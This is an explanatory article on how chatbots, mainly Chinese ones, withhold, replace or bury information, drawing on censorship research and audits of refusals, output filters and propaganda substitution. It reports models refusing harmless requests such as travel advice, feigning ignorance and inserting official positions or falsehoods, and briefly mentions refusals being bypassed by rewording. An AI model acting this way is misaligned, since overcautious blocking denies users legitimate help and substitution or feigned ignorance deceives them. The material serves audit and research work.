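# How language models withhold, replace and crowd out information: a classification from censorship research

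## What censorship research studies, and where a chatbot can withhold information

Information control is any practice that shapes what people can find out by withholding, replacing or crowding out information. Political scientists have studied for decades how governments do this, mostly in newspapers, broadcasting and social media. More recently, some have begun to study language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and DeepSeek. These programs learn from large amounts of text and answer questions in ordinary prose. A language model can refuse a question, deflect it, leave out important facts, replace them with a falsehood or an official position, or crowd them out with a favoured account. None of this has to be deliberate, and much of it has nothing to do with politics. For example, the big chatbots all decline to explain how to build a bomb.

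Liu Xiaobo was a Chinese writer and human rights defender who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010 and died in detention in 2017. For *Controlling information in the age of AI*, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders asked three Chinese chatbots (DeepSeek, Baidu's Ernie and Alibaba's Qwen) about his life. None gave any information, and the reply that the group reproduces ends with "Let's change the subject." When the testers asked DeepSeek to list Chinese Nobel laureates, several scientists' names appeared on the screen, and then the whole text vanished as the letters "Liu" came up. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, and one Chinese model described Liu as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology.

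Unlike someone who gets the refusal, someone who gets the answer about the Japanese scientist may not know to look elsewhere. It's also hard to tell what caused that answer. Pan and Xu point out that a wildly wrong answer can come from a content filter or from a model that was trained on too little text about the subject and made something up.

### Fear, friction and flooding

Much of the vocabulary here comes from the political scientist Margaret Roberts. In *Censored* (2018), her book about the Chinese internet, she asks why a government would censor information when people can get around the censorship. She argues that a leaky system suits the government because censorship mostly works as a tax on information. Getting around it takes time and money and is annoying, so most people don't bother most of the time. She sorts the methods of censorship into fear, friction and flooding.

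Fear is the threat of punishment. Chinese courts repeatedly sentenced the journalist Zhang Zhan to prison after she documented the Covid-19 outbreak in Wuhan. According to *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (Roberts, 2017), the government aims such threats at people with an audience, such as journalists, activists, academics and entertainers. Ordinary people who discuss politics online face little risk.

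Friction makes information harder to reach without putting it off limits. Roberts's doctoral dissertation, *Fear, Friction, and Flooding* (2014), describes what happened after Google stopped filtering its Chinese search results in 2010. The government blocked Google's unfiltered Hong Kong site and slowed its other services, so that Gmail loaded for only about one request in four. Google's share of the Chinese search market fell from almost a quarter in 2010 to 3% in 2013. The slowdown doesn't explain the whole decline, because the Hong Kong site was blocked outright and some observers thought Google was already losing to its local rival Baidu. Roberts's interviews are better evidence of the slowdown's effect. Most of the young people she met who had used Gmail before the dispute had switched to Chinese providers, and many didn't know that the government was behind the slow speeds. A minority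 did know, and kept using Google out of defiance.

Flooding buries information under other content. Unlike friction, which makes unwelcome information harder to get, it makes everything else easier to get. Chinese newspapers get instructions to run coordinated articles during major political meetings and other sensitive periods. Roberts traced the practice by collecting the papers' online editions, measuring how similar their articles were, and checking the near-duplicates against leaked propaganda directives. State employees who post online under false names do similar work. Leaked emails from a local propaganda office suggest that the aim is mainly to prevent debates rather than win them.

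Governments have reason to prefer the quieter methods because censorship through fear only works if people know about it, and people who notice censorship tend to react badly. Roberts compared pairs of similar users who had written similar posts, one of which censors had removed. The users who lost a post were more likely to keep writing about the topic and to complain about censorship. In another experiment, readers who ran into a simulated block page were more likely to keep reading about the blocked topic and less likely afterwards to support internet regulation. Real blocks can backfire too. When the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram during the 2014 protests in Hong Kong, Instagram use in mainland China fell, but Roberts and her co-author William Hobbs believe the block also prompted millions of downloads of VPNs, software that gets around such blocks. People who installed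 one could then also read Twitter and Wikipedia.

By contrast, few people tried to get around the controls they had got used to. In a 2015 survey of urban residents, only 52% of internet users knew that the Great Firewall (the system that blocks foreign websites) existed and that people could get around it. Just 5% of all respondents had ever done so. The rest mostly said that they had no reason to or didn't know how; few mentioned fear. So the government saves fear for influential people and uses less visible methods on everybody else, as Roberts said in an interview for The Monkey Cage's *China is weaponizing online distraction* (2018). These methods work less well when people want the news badly enough to make the effort to get around censorship. Many more people turned to VPNs in the days after the 2015 explosion in Tianjin.

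### The state sets limits and companies apply them

Private companies do much of China's censoring, an arrangement called delegated enforcement. The government sets the limits, and the companies monitor and remove content on their own platforms. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, monitors the companies and can fine them or shut them down. Pan and Xu therefore use "censorship" to mean restrictions that the government mandates and the law compels companies to carry out.

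Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, treat the developers of language models as a new kind of intermediary in this system. A developer has to turn a phrase like "national unity" into something software can apply. Letting a forbidden answer through can bring a penalty, while refusing a harmless question mostly annoys a customer, so companies are likely to block more than the state itself would have. Roberts's category of fear still applies, but it is the company that fears punishment, and the user sees only the results.

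The main rules for chatbots are the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't cover a laboratory that builds a model but never offers it to that public. Article 4 requires providers to uphold the "Core Socialist Values" and keep out content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security or harms the nation's image. The list also covers terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity and false information, much of which regulators in any country might object to. The same article tells providers to make their output more accurate and reliable, and it's not obvious what they should do when an accurate answer would harm the nation's image.

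Article 17 requires providers of services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. The wording about mobilisation fits research showing that Chinese censors mainly target text that helps people organise. Other articles make the provider responsible, as the producer, for whatever the service generates. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop it, remove it, correct the problem through measures such as further training, and report it. Violations can lead to an order to suspend the service.

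Technical standards set numerical requirements for this. According to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026), an analysis by CEIAS, a research institute in Bratislava, a provider must maintain a list of at least 10,000 keywords and submit a test set of 2,000 questions. Its model must respond acceptably to at least 90% of the questions, either by refusing or by giving an answer that stays within official limits. But it may refuse no more than 5% of the harmless questions in the set. CEIAS thinks the companies most likely write those harmless questions themselves, in which case a model could pass comfortably and still refuse other harmless questions that come near a sensitive topic.

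By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the national filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's periodic notice of completed filings, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 apps and functions, which run on models already on file, had registered with local offices. At the end of 2025, the figures were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

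The regulator also follows up. Pan and Xu quote its account of a 2025 campaign, during which the developer Baichuan dropped questionable data sources and tightened its rules for collecting web text, and two other companies improved the software that blocks politically sensitive and pornographic material. This doesn't prove that the Measures caused any particular answer, and Pan and Xu say their comparison of models can't establish that either.

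### Where an answer can change on its way to the user

People use the name "DeepSeek" for both a model and a chatbot. A model is essentially a file of billions of numbers, called weights, that are used to predict what comes next in a stretch of text. A chatbot is a product that a company builds around a model. DeepSeek lets anyone download the weights of R1, the model it released in January 2025, so people can run R1 outside DeepSeek's app. Researchers often study R1 because they can compare the model with the chatbot.

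The earliest influence on a model's answer is the text it learns from. Pan and Xu note that decades of censorship have left some information, such as material on protests, largely missing from Chinese text online. A model that learns from what remains will have gaps, even if nobody at the company that built it decided to hide anything.

In a second round of training, the developer shows the model examples of good answers, or has people or other software rate its answers, and adjusts the weights to make the preferred kind more likely. This is how models learn to be polite and to refuse requests for malware, and a developer can use the same method to teach political answers. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, found signs of such training in the downloadable R1. The model normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but on many questions about Chinese politics it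 skipped the reasoning and gave a refusal or a stock statement praising China's position. The pattern appeared in privately run copies, where no DeepSeek server could interfere, so the cause has to be in the weights. Naseh and colleagues think design choices in training are the likely source, though they can't see DeepSeek's training process.

All other withholding happens outside the model's weights. The company that runs a service can put hidden instructions before the user's message, telling the model what tone to take or which topics to avoid. CEIAS sent its questions through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to various hosts, and warns that the same question can get different answers through different routes, perhaps because the hosts add different instructions or run different variants of the model. Many chatbots also search the web and pass the results to the model. If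 the search engine has already dropped the relevant pages, the user may not get the information even if the model summarises the remaining pages faithfully.

The last layer consists of filters, which are separate programs that check what the user types and what the model writes. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes filters in DeepSeek's official app that run on the company's servers and can interrupt or overwrite a response on a sensitive topic. Such a filter would explain the vanishing list of Nobel laureates, with the model producing the name and the filter removing the text. A service can also act on more than a single reply. Pan and Xu found that some prompts made Ernie Bot suggest a new topic and then erase the whole conversation, and they also list restrictions on the user's account.

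*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's own paper, gives a rough idea of how much difference filters can make. On 1,120 test questions about crime, discrimination, harm and ethics, R1 declined 5.6% of the time by itself and 27.3% of the time with the company's "risk control system" around it. Unsafe answers fell from 25.2% to 8.5%. The model's weights were identical in both runs. This was a safety test, so it doesn't directly show how filters affect answers to political questions. OpenAI's o1 declined 50.4% of the same questions, and DeepSeek's researchers presume that strict filtering was the reason. They can't confirm this because OpenAI doesn't release o1's weights, so outsiders can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or a filter.

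The effects of training text and of later training are in the weights, so they are present in every downloaded copy and in products built on it, including products in countries where the Interim Measures have no force. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which reviews *R1dacted* among other work, reports that R1's behaviour also carries over to models distilled from it, meaning models that learn by imitating its answers. Hidden instructions, search results and filters are part of the service and don't come with the download, but a new host can add its own instructions and filters or train the model further. Independent groups have retrained R1 on factual answers to the questions it used to avoid, and the resulting versions refuse less.

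### What differs from older censorship

A social media censor decides whether each post stays up or comes down. In a chatbot, the restriction applies to requests. Liu and colleagues point out that there is no fixed set of posts to police, so the restriction has to handle every new question and every new way of phrasing it. It also affects tasks that platform censorship never touched, such as drafting a letter or translating a leaflet, and it can block requests that seem harmless. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong.

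A refusal is also much harder for anyone else to see. Researchers can find and count deleted posts, and Roberts's matched pairs depended on that, but only the person who asked sees a chatbot's refusal. Nobody outside the company has a record of what millions of users asked and failed to get, so researchers have to write their own questions and hope that they resemble the real ones. Pan and Xu also caution that they queried the models through programming interfaces, and that people who use the consumer apps may have a different experience.

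Finally, chatbots nearly always give some reply, as they did in Pan and Xu's tests. People can see that a blocked website won't load, although Roberts notes that many blame a technical fault. A chatbot may instead apologise, change the subject or confidently state a falsehood. Pan and Xu suggest that this could make censorship harder to recognise, especially for people who came to learn the basics and have nothing to check the answer against. They did not study users, so this is a conjecture, and it can't hold equally for every kind of reply, since censorship is very conspicuous when, for example, a list of Nobel laureates disappears halfway through.

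## Five forms of control and how to tell them apart

To label a chatbot's answer, an auditor needs the question, the answer and a reference fact list. This list is written before the chatbot is tested and contains the facts that an adequate answer should include. For the question "Who was Liu Xiaobo?", a short list could have five facts: he was a Chinese writer, he campaigned for political reform and an end to one-party rule, the Chinese government imprisoned him, he won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010, and he died in detention in 2017. The auditor then applies four tests.

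1. Does the response say, or plainly show, that the model won't answer? If so, it is a refusal.
2. If not, are important facts from the list missing? If none are, go to test 4.
3. What does the response contain where those facts should be? If it turns to another question, a generality or an official channel, it is a deflection. If it answers the question but leaves silent gaps, it is an omission. If it puts a false claim or an official position in their place, it is a substitution.
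4. If the facts are there, does an account that the user didn't ask for outweigh them? If so, it is narrative flooding. If not, none of the five forms applies.

The answers below are made up to show what each form could look like.

| Form | Invented answer to "Who was Liu Xiaobo?" | Facts included |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I'm sorry, I can't discuss this person." | 0 of 5 |
| Deflection | "Chinese literature has a very long history. Would you like to hear about the poets of the Tang dynasty?" | 0 of 5 |
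| Omission | "Liu Xiaobo was a Chinese writer and literary critic. He was born in Changchun in 1955 and taught literature in Beijing." | 1 of 5 |
| Substitution | "Liu Xiaobo was a criminal who broke Chinese law. Foreign praise for him is interference in China's internal affairs." | 0 of 5 |
| Narrative flooding | One sentence with all five facts, then six paragraphs on poverty reduction, China's legal system and the bias of the Nobel Committee | 5 of 5 |

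The last column shows fact coverage, the share of the list that an answer contains. Coverage alone isn't enough to classify the answers, since three very different replies score zero and the flooded one scores 100%.

### Difficult boundaries

Models sometimes announce a refusal and then do the task anyway, or agree to do it and then don't. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models turn down harmful requests, so judges a response by what it delivers. The same rule makes sense here. A response that says "I can't discuss politics" and then gives all five facts about Liu is not a refusal. An error message such as "Blocked for safety reasons" counts as a refusal, even though the model wrote nothing. A blank screen could be a network fault, so the auditor should try again before labelling it. If a filter deletes a finished answer, as happened with DeepSeek's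 list of Nobel laureates, the label should describe what the user is left with.

The line between refusal and deflection is harder to draw, and researchers put it in different places. When Liu and colleagues asked the Chinese model Kimi for help with a lawful petition in a Canadian city, it supplied a detailed plan. When they asked about Chinese cities, it wrote about citizens' right to express opinions "in accordance with the law" and pointed to official channels. Their codebook counts a reply that only refers the user to official channels as a refusal, because the user gets no help. Under the tests above, such a reply is a deflection unless the model also says it won't help. Liu and colleagues use "deflection" mainly for heavily qualified answers that give some of the requested help, which would usually count as omissions here.

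These choices affect results. In the Chinese-language version of their experiment, Chinese models refused requests about China 18 percentage points more often than the same requests about foreign countries. When the researchers also counted heavily qualified answers as failures to help, the gap was 32 points.

A petition plan isn't a set of facts. For a task like this, the auditor can list the parts the finished work should have, such as a timetable, a notice and a signature sheet, and then apply the same tests.

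To tell deflection from omission, it helps to imagine a reader who has never heard of Liu Xiaobo. This reader could say who he was after reading the omission in the table, and might well be satisfied, but couldn't after reading the deflection.

An auditor also has to distinguish omission from brevity, because no answer contains everything. Pan and Xu required only basic facts. An answer about Gao Yu had to say that she is a journalist and that the authorities arrested her, and an answer about George Orwell's *1984* had to say that it is a novel and name its author. With a longer list of required facts, they would have found more omissions, including in good short answers. Whether an answer omits something therefore depends on the list, and an auditor who writes the list after reading the answers can find an omission in almost any of them. If the user asked for a single sentence, the list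 should be shorter.

The difference between omission and substitution can depend on details that are easy to miss. *Refusal Steering* (García-Ferrero, Montero and Orus, 2025) includes guidelines for a model judge, a language model that labels another model's responses. In one of its examples, the answer to a question about what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 describes New Year celebrations and never mentions the protests or the military crackdown. This is a substitution because the answer puts false claims in place of the protests. It describes tiger-shaped lanterns for the Year of the Tiger, but 1989 was a Year of the Snake. An auditor who checked only for missing facts would mistake it for an omission, especially since people in Beijing presumably did celebrate the New Year.

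A substitution doesn't have to contain anything false, though. The sentence "The Chinese government regards Liu as a criminal" is accurate and would be useful in a full biography, but as the whole answer it gives the reader only the official position. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked models to repeat passages from Wikipedia, so the correct answer was known. DeepSeek replaced a passage about Taiwan with text calling the island an "inalienable part of China".

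Other cases are less clear. One Chinese model answered Pan and Xu's question about internet censorship without mentioning the Great Firewall, and wrote that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law". Pan and Xu classify this as avoidance, their term for answers that leave out key information. Substitution fits better, because the answer gives the official description of the system in place of the real one, though two careful auditors could disagree.

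Narrative flooding is the hardest form to judge because there is no clear point at which extra material begins to outweigh the facts. Background is fine when it helps with the question, as a paragraph on the 1989 protests would in an answer about Liu's life. Six paragraphs on poverty reduction would be flooding. Caveats and moral commentary may be irritating, but they don't count as flooding if the facts still dominate and the reader gets a complete answer. De Keulenaar (2025) studied such language in *LLMs and the generation of moderate speech* by putting 526 controversial questions from Reddit to eight models. Questions that scored high for risk tended to draw refusals or moralising language.

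The tests also apply to only one response at a time. Flooding can happen across many responses or in a model's training texts, and an auditor needs other data to find it there.

### Announced and unannounced control

Control is announced if the response itself tells the user that the model or service is withholding something. Announced control is not the same as refusal, although most refusals are announced and the other forms usually aren't.

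Suppose the chatbot replies, "I have no information about anyone called Liu Xiaobo." This is a refusal under the first test, because the user can see that no answer is coming. Yet the user doesn't learn that there is anything to withhold. García-Ferrero and colleagues call this kind of reply "feigned ignorance", which implies that the model has the information. If it really doesn't, the same reply is honest and nothing is being withheld.

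A model can also refuse openly but give a doubtful reason. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 declined to repeat the Wikipedia article on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, mainly on the grounds that it was too long and complex. The article was among the longest 3% in the collection, but Dai and colleagues found more than 380 instances in which GPT-4.1 had repeated longer ones. The user knows that the text is missing but may be wrong about why.

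It's therefore worth recording the stated reason for a refusal separately from the form of control. Li and colleagues offer workable categories: no reason, a lack of ability, the provider's rules, or the ethics of the request. These describe the reason the response gives, which may have little to do with what caused the refusal.

An answer can also include a notice that something is missing. GPT-5 sometimes offered to repeat a text with the graphic parts removed, and a user who accepts knows that the result is incomplete. Omission is silent by definition, so an answer with such a notice is better described as a partial refusal. An example would be "I can't go into his trial, but Liu was a Chinese writer who won the Nobel Peace Prize." User studies would be needed to find out how much the notice helps people in practice.

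### When to give two labels

Some responses use more than one form of control. One invented example is "I can't discuss Liu Xiaobo. China is governed by law, and its people enjoy extensive rights and freedoms." The first sentence is a refusal, and the second gives an official position instead of an answer. The auditor should label the reply both a refusal and a substitution. If it were labeled only a refusal, a count of official talking points would omit it, and if it were labeled only a substitution, the record would not show that the model refused to answer.

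A refusal followed by an offer, such as "I can't discuss Liu Xiaobo. Would you like to talk about Tang poetry?", needs only the refusal label. It isn't also a deflection, because in a deflection the model changes the subject without admitting that it is declining. A second label for every such offer would also mostly record politeness, since Li and colleagues found an offer to talk about or help with something else in 55% of the refusals they studied.

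The other common mixture combines omission and substitution, as in another invented answer: "Liu Xiaobo was a Chinese writer who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2010. He spent his last years teaching in Norway." The answer omits his campaign for political reform and substitutes a false story for his imprisonment and death in detention. Both labels apply because different facts are missing in different ways. If a false story replaces everything that is missing, "substitution" is enough, because every substitution leaves something out.

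The sequence needs a small correction to catch flooding. If an answer gives three of the five facts but buries them under six paragraphs of official history, the auditor would label it an omission at test 3 and never reach test 4. The auditor should therefore also run test 4 on any response that contains at least one of the facts. When a study needs exactly one label per response, the simplest rule is to keep the first label that applies and report how many responses qualified for a second.

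### How the forms fit fear, friction and flooding

Roberts's categories describe how censorship works on people, and the five forms describe what is in a response, so a one-to-one match was unlikely.

Refusal fits friction well, because a refused user can still reword the question or look elsewhere with some effort. Liu and colleagues draw the same comparison, since software got past many of the refusals in their tests by rewording the request.

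Omission fits the category of friction less well. Someone who reads a smooth two-sentence biography of Liu doesn't know there is more to find, so they never decide that looking for it isn't worth the trouble. The closest parallel is rearranged search results, which Roberts counted as friction in her interview with The Monkey Cage. People who see only the first page of results also don't know what has moved to the fifth.

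Deflection resembles flooding as well as friction. Roberts describes flooding as censorship through distraction, and a sudden offer to discuss Tang poetry distracts the user from the question. Narrative flooding is the obvious counterpart to Roberts's flooding, but it differs in setting. On social media, thousands of posts compete for attention, whereas a chatbot user reads a single reply to a specific question.

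None of the five forms corresponds to fear. The closest equivalent is suspending a user's account, which Pan and Xu list as a possible restriction. Suspension penalises a person, and an auditor who collects responses through an API may never see it. Li and colleagues worry that moralising refusals could make people feel ashamed, especially when they ask about self-harm. This concern is real, but such shame is very different from the fear of being imprisoned.

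Substitution both takes information away, as censorship does, and supplies a message, as propaganda does. Pan and Xu treat completely inaccurate answers as a sign of censorship because such answers withhold the correct information and make it harder to get. This reasoning fits the answer that called Liu a Japanese nuclear scientist, which promotes nobody's cause. It fits less well when an answer calls him a criminal, because the reader loses the facts and also receives the government's opinion of him, and "friction" describes only the loss. An audit should therefore count false claims and official positions separately, even though both are substitutions.

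### How other schemes divide the same responses

Researchers have proposed several ways to classify these responses, mostly for narrower purposes. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) examines how models from Western countries, China and Russia describe political figures. It distinguishes hard censorship, where the model won't answer, from soft censorship, where it leaves out something important. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines five response strategies for a study of how users react to refusals. The table compares these two schemes with the three already mentioned.

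| Scheme | Categories | What it can separate | What it can't separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noels and colleagues | Hard censorship (error messages, canned refusals, generated refusals) and soft censorship | Open refusals from silent gaps | Deflection from refusal, since wholly off-topic replies count as hard; it sets false descriptions aside and has no place for flooding |
| Pan and Xu | Refusal, plus three patterns of completely inaccurate answer: refutation, avoidance, fabrication | Disputing the question, leaving out the answer and making one up | Deflection from omission, as both can be avoidance; smaller gaps and flooding go unlabelled |
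| García-Ferrero and colleagues | Twelve labels, from direct refusal to propaganda replacement and nonsense | Many kinds of evasion, such as vagueness, moral lecturing and claimed ignorance | Anything in the final score, which records only refusal or non-refusal; no label for facts buried under other material |
| Li and colleagues | Full, partial or no compliance; the reason given; explicit or implicit wording; features such as apologies | What a model did from what it announced, and one stated reason from another | Kinds of partial answer, which the study doesn't analyse further; true answers from false ones |
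| Zheng and colleagues | Direct refusal, refusal with explanation, redirection, partial compliance, full compliance | Replies that admit to declining from replies that don't | Deflection from omission, as both can be partial compliance; no place for substitution or flooding |

Some of these gaps come from the purpose of the studies. Li and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues both began with requests that could be harmful, such as asking for someone's private information. They focus mainly on how to refuse, and the accuracy of the answer matters less. A confident biography of Liu as a Japanese scientist looks like what the user asked for, and Li and colleagues' definitions would let it count as full compliance.

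The twelve labels in *Refusal Steering* are the broadest set, and most of them fit easily into the five forms. "Deflection with alternative" begins with an explicit rejection, so it counts as a refusal here despite its name. Misinformation, propaganda replacement and "question invalidation", where the reply dismisses the question as incorrect, are normally substitutions. Extreme vagueness and topic redirection are mostly deflections. Hypothetical framing may not be control at all if the reply includes the facts. A nonsensical reply, such as the same phrase repeated over and over, is a malfunction and falls outside the five forms. However, the judge has to reduce all twelve labels to a yes or no, so a polite "I can't help with that" and a paragraph of state propaganda get the same result.

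The most consequential disagreement is over false answers. Pan and Xu count the "Japanese scientist" answer as a fabrication and a possible sign of censorship. Noels and colleagues would exclude it as a hallucination, meaning a falsehood the model produced by accident. They think a company is unlikely to make its model hallucinate on purpose. They're probably right about most cases, since models often make things up about obscure people. But their judge marked 8.8% of responses as hallucinations and only 3.3% as refusals, so they excluded more than twice as many answers as the refusals they studied, and their analysis misses any substitutions among the excluded answers.

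The words "hard" and "soft" can also mislead, because different works define them differently. Citizen Lab's *A Comparison of Search Censorship in China* (2023) uses "hard" for a search that returns nothing and "soft" for one that returns results only from authorised sources, such as government websites and state-aligned media. Noels and colleagues use "soft" for an answer that omits praise or blame most other models mention, regardless of where the rest of the answer comes from. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) also includes historical revisionism under "soft", which would make soft censorship partly a form of substitution. Findings about "soft censorship" in these works can't be compared without checking what each one counted.

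### Form and cause are separate questions

One could object that these categories describe text and ignore intent, which is what people want to know about. A model that learned to hide Liu's imprisonment and a model whose training data never mentioned it could write the same two sentences. Classifying both outputs as omission, a form of "information control", may seem to accuse the second model's developer of something it didn't do.

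The label is meant to describe only what a response contains, not why. An auditor can establish the content from the response and the fact list, but finding the cause takes comparisons, for example between countries, languages or versions of a model. Noels and colleagues define censorship as deliberate but add that intent is often impossible to assess, so they use the word without requiring intent.

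Labels that include the cause of a response are harder to apply. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* treats censorship as the subset of refusals that suppress politically sensitive content rather than, say, dangerous instructions. The distinction is reasonable, but "I can't help with that" can belong to either group, so a researcher has to determine the cause before applying the label. With the five forms, a researcher can label the response first and keep the label if later evidence changes the explanation.

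Keeping the two apart also avoids treating every unannounced omission as misconduct. Zheng and colleagues define partial compliance as a deliberately vague or incomplete response that doesn't state a refusal. They recommend it for potentially harmful requests, partly because users prefer it to an outright refusal. Dai and colleagues call similar behaviour deceptive. Noels and colleagues would count it as soft censorship in an answer about a political figure. All three could be describing the same kind of text. Whether it is considerate, deceptive or repressive depends on what the user asked for and why the information is missing, and people will disagree about that even when they agree on the form.

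Some forms of control are harder to identify from the reply than others. In Liu and colleagues' study, two AI reviewers agreed on 96.6% of responses when they only had to say whether the model had refused. When they also had to separate full help from partial help, agreement fell to 86.5%. Identifying omission requires this same kind of judgement, and the result also depends on who wrote the fact list.

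The word "control" suggests that someone is doing the controlling, even if we explain that it needn't be deliberate. A weak model with gaps in its knowledge of every subject would receive many omission and substitution labels. Its bad answer about Liu would be weak evidence of control unless we also tested it on subjects unlikely to be censored, such as Norwegian novelists.

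## Refusal and blocking

Refusal is the easiest of the five forms to count, because the response shows that no answer is coming. It's harder to tell where a refusal came from. The user may read "Sorry, I can't answer that" whether the model wrote it or a separate filter inserted it.

### Errors, canned messages and composed refusals

Noels and colleagues distinguish three kinds of refusal. In an error refusal, the service returns an error instead of an answer. In a canned refusal, it returns the same fixed message to many different questions. In a composed refusal (which they call "generated"), the model writes the message itself, so the wording tends to vary. The researchers assume that errors and canned messages come from filters around the model, and that composed refusals come from its training.

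One study checked 14 models' answers to requests for information about 2,371 political figures for errors, canned messages and refusals composed by the model. Only DeepSeek and Google's Gemini returned errors. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT gave canned messages, and Baidu's model did so in rare cases. Every model composed some refusals, but YandexGPT, Alibaba's Qwen and the French model Mistral did so most often.

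Identical refusals don't always come from a filter. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2026, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues recorded DeepSeek giving the same two-sentence refusal 36 times. The network traffic showed that no filter was involved, so the model must have produced the refusal itself. A filter's message can also be mistaken for the model's own, because when ByteDance's chatbot Doubao blocks a question, its fixed apology appears on the page like any other answer. An explicit error is therefore the clearest sign of a filter, and in other cases it helps to inspect the traffic between the company's server and the user's browser.

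### What happens between the server and the screen

Ablove and colleagues tested five Chinese chat services in March 2025. With three experts on Chinese information controls, they wrote 80 questions likely to trigger censorship, each in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese. Software typed each question into the services' ordinary web pages, starting a new conversation each time, and ran through the whole list five times. The researchers intercepted and decrypted the traffic to compare what the server sent with what the page displayed.

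Blocking happened at three stages. At the input stage, the service rejected the question before searching the web or writing anything. DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen and Doubao generally blocked the same questions in all five runs. All four rejected the Chinese versions of "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" and "What does 'May 35th' mean?" May 35th is code for 4 June, the date of the crackdown.

The second stage is the web search. Baidu's chatbot sometimes stopped before it delivered any results. DeepSeek, Kimi and Baidu also stopped later, after the links had reached the browser but before the answer began.

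At the output stage, the service blocks an answer after the model has written some or all of it. When the researchers asked Qwen who leads China, the server sent a correct answer naming Xi Jinping, but the page showed an error message that first gave a connection problem as the cause and then warned of inappropriate content.

Output blocking can make an answer vanish while someone is reading it. A model writes its answer bit by bit, and the service sends each piece immediately so that people don't have to wait. A filter can only check what the model has already written, so if the sensitive words come late, the browser has already displayed everything before them. The page then replaces it all with an error message. The company could avoid this by holding back every answer until the check was finished, but that would make the service slower.

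On DeepSeek and Qwen, blocked answers were on average nearly as long as complete ones, so almost the whole text had arrived before it disappeared. Kimi tended to cut answers off earlier. Baidu's server sent the full answer, but the page displayed only part of it, sometimes just a word or two. A user could easily mistake this for a glitch, but the researchers ruled out a slow browser because particular questions kept producing the same result.

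Output blocking was also much less predictable than input blocking. Of the 349 questions that triggered an output block at least once, only 29 triggered one in all five runs. The results vary because the model words its answer differently each time and the filter reacts to the words. "Who is the leader of China?" was one of the 29, since it's hard to answer without Xi's name.

The services differed enormously in how much they blocked:

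| Service | Questions blocked at least once (of 240) | Where most blocks happened |
|---|---|---|
| Baidu | 186 (78%) | Output (79% of blocks) |
| Kimi | 117 (49%) | Output (53%), then after the search (32%) |
| DeepSeek | 88 (37%) | Output (62%) |
| Qwen | 62 (26%) | Input (74%) |
| Doubao | 14 (6%) | Input (89%) |

All five companies work under the same national rules, so the differences presumably come from their own choices. The study wasn't designed to measure refusals or evasive answers that come from training, so Doubao's low figure doesn't show that its answers were more candid.

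The language of the question made little difference to the totals, but it affected which questions the services blocked. When asked in English, Qwen rejected two of the three questions about disputed territory at the input stage, but it usually answered them when asked in Chinese. The researchers found the same pattern of input blocking when they connected from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan, so these filters also affect users abroad.

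These percentages describe a list of questions chosen to set off filters, not ordinary use, and all five services have changed since.

### Blocking outside China

Western companies have used the same technique, and elections are the best-documented case. Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025), in *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, tested chatbots on the 2024 European Parliament and US presidential elections. Gemini answered only 2% of the questions. Microsoft's Copilot usually gave a fixed reply that it couldn't respond to the topic and suggested trying Bing. Copilot's blocking rate depended heavily on the language. It blocked 93% of questions about the European election in English and 23% in Greek.

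Three months later, the researchers repeated some of the questions in four languages and found that Copilot's blocking rate had fallen to roughly 30% in all of them. Microsoft hadn't explained the change, so they discovered it by chance. An audit of a filter can therefore go out of date even if the underlying model stays the same.

Stanusch and colleagues want chatbots to block election questions more often and more consistently, because they think a refusal is better than a wrong answer. ChatGPT, which blocked very little, gave them the false answer that no EU member state makes voting in European elections compulsory, although Belgium does. I think errors like this support their view, but a blanket block would also leave a voter who asks when the polls close without an answer.

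### How often the models refused in Pan and Xu's study

Pan and Xu measured refusal in the models' responses but didn't try to distinguish refusals caused by filters from those caused by training. They drew their 145 questions from events that Chinese censors had removed from social media, Human Rights Watch reports on China from 2015 to 2022, and Chinese-language Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually. They asked nine models every question in 100 separate conversations, in random order each time, but couldn't complete all 100 with Baidu's Ernie Bot.

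When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five models from outside China refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. The Chinese models' answers were also generally shorter, with BaiChuan's averaging only 172 characters. Refusals are usually short, but they don't fully explain this difference, because the Chinese models still gave shorter answers on average after Pan and Xu removed the refusals.

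Pan and Xu then tried to rule out innocent explanations. One is that the models learned from Chinese text that censors had already removed material from. If this were the main cause, the models should refuse much less often in English. All the models did refuse less in English, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and foreign models. This is decent evidence that training text isn't the whole explanation, but it isn't conclusive, because what a model learns in one language can affect its answers in another.

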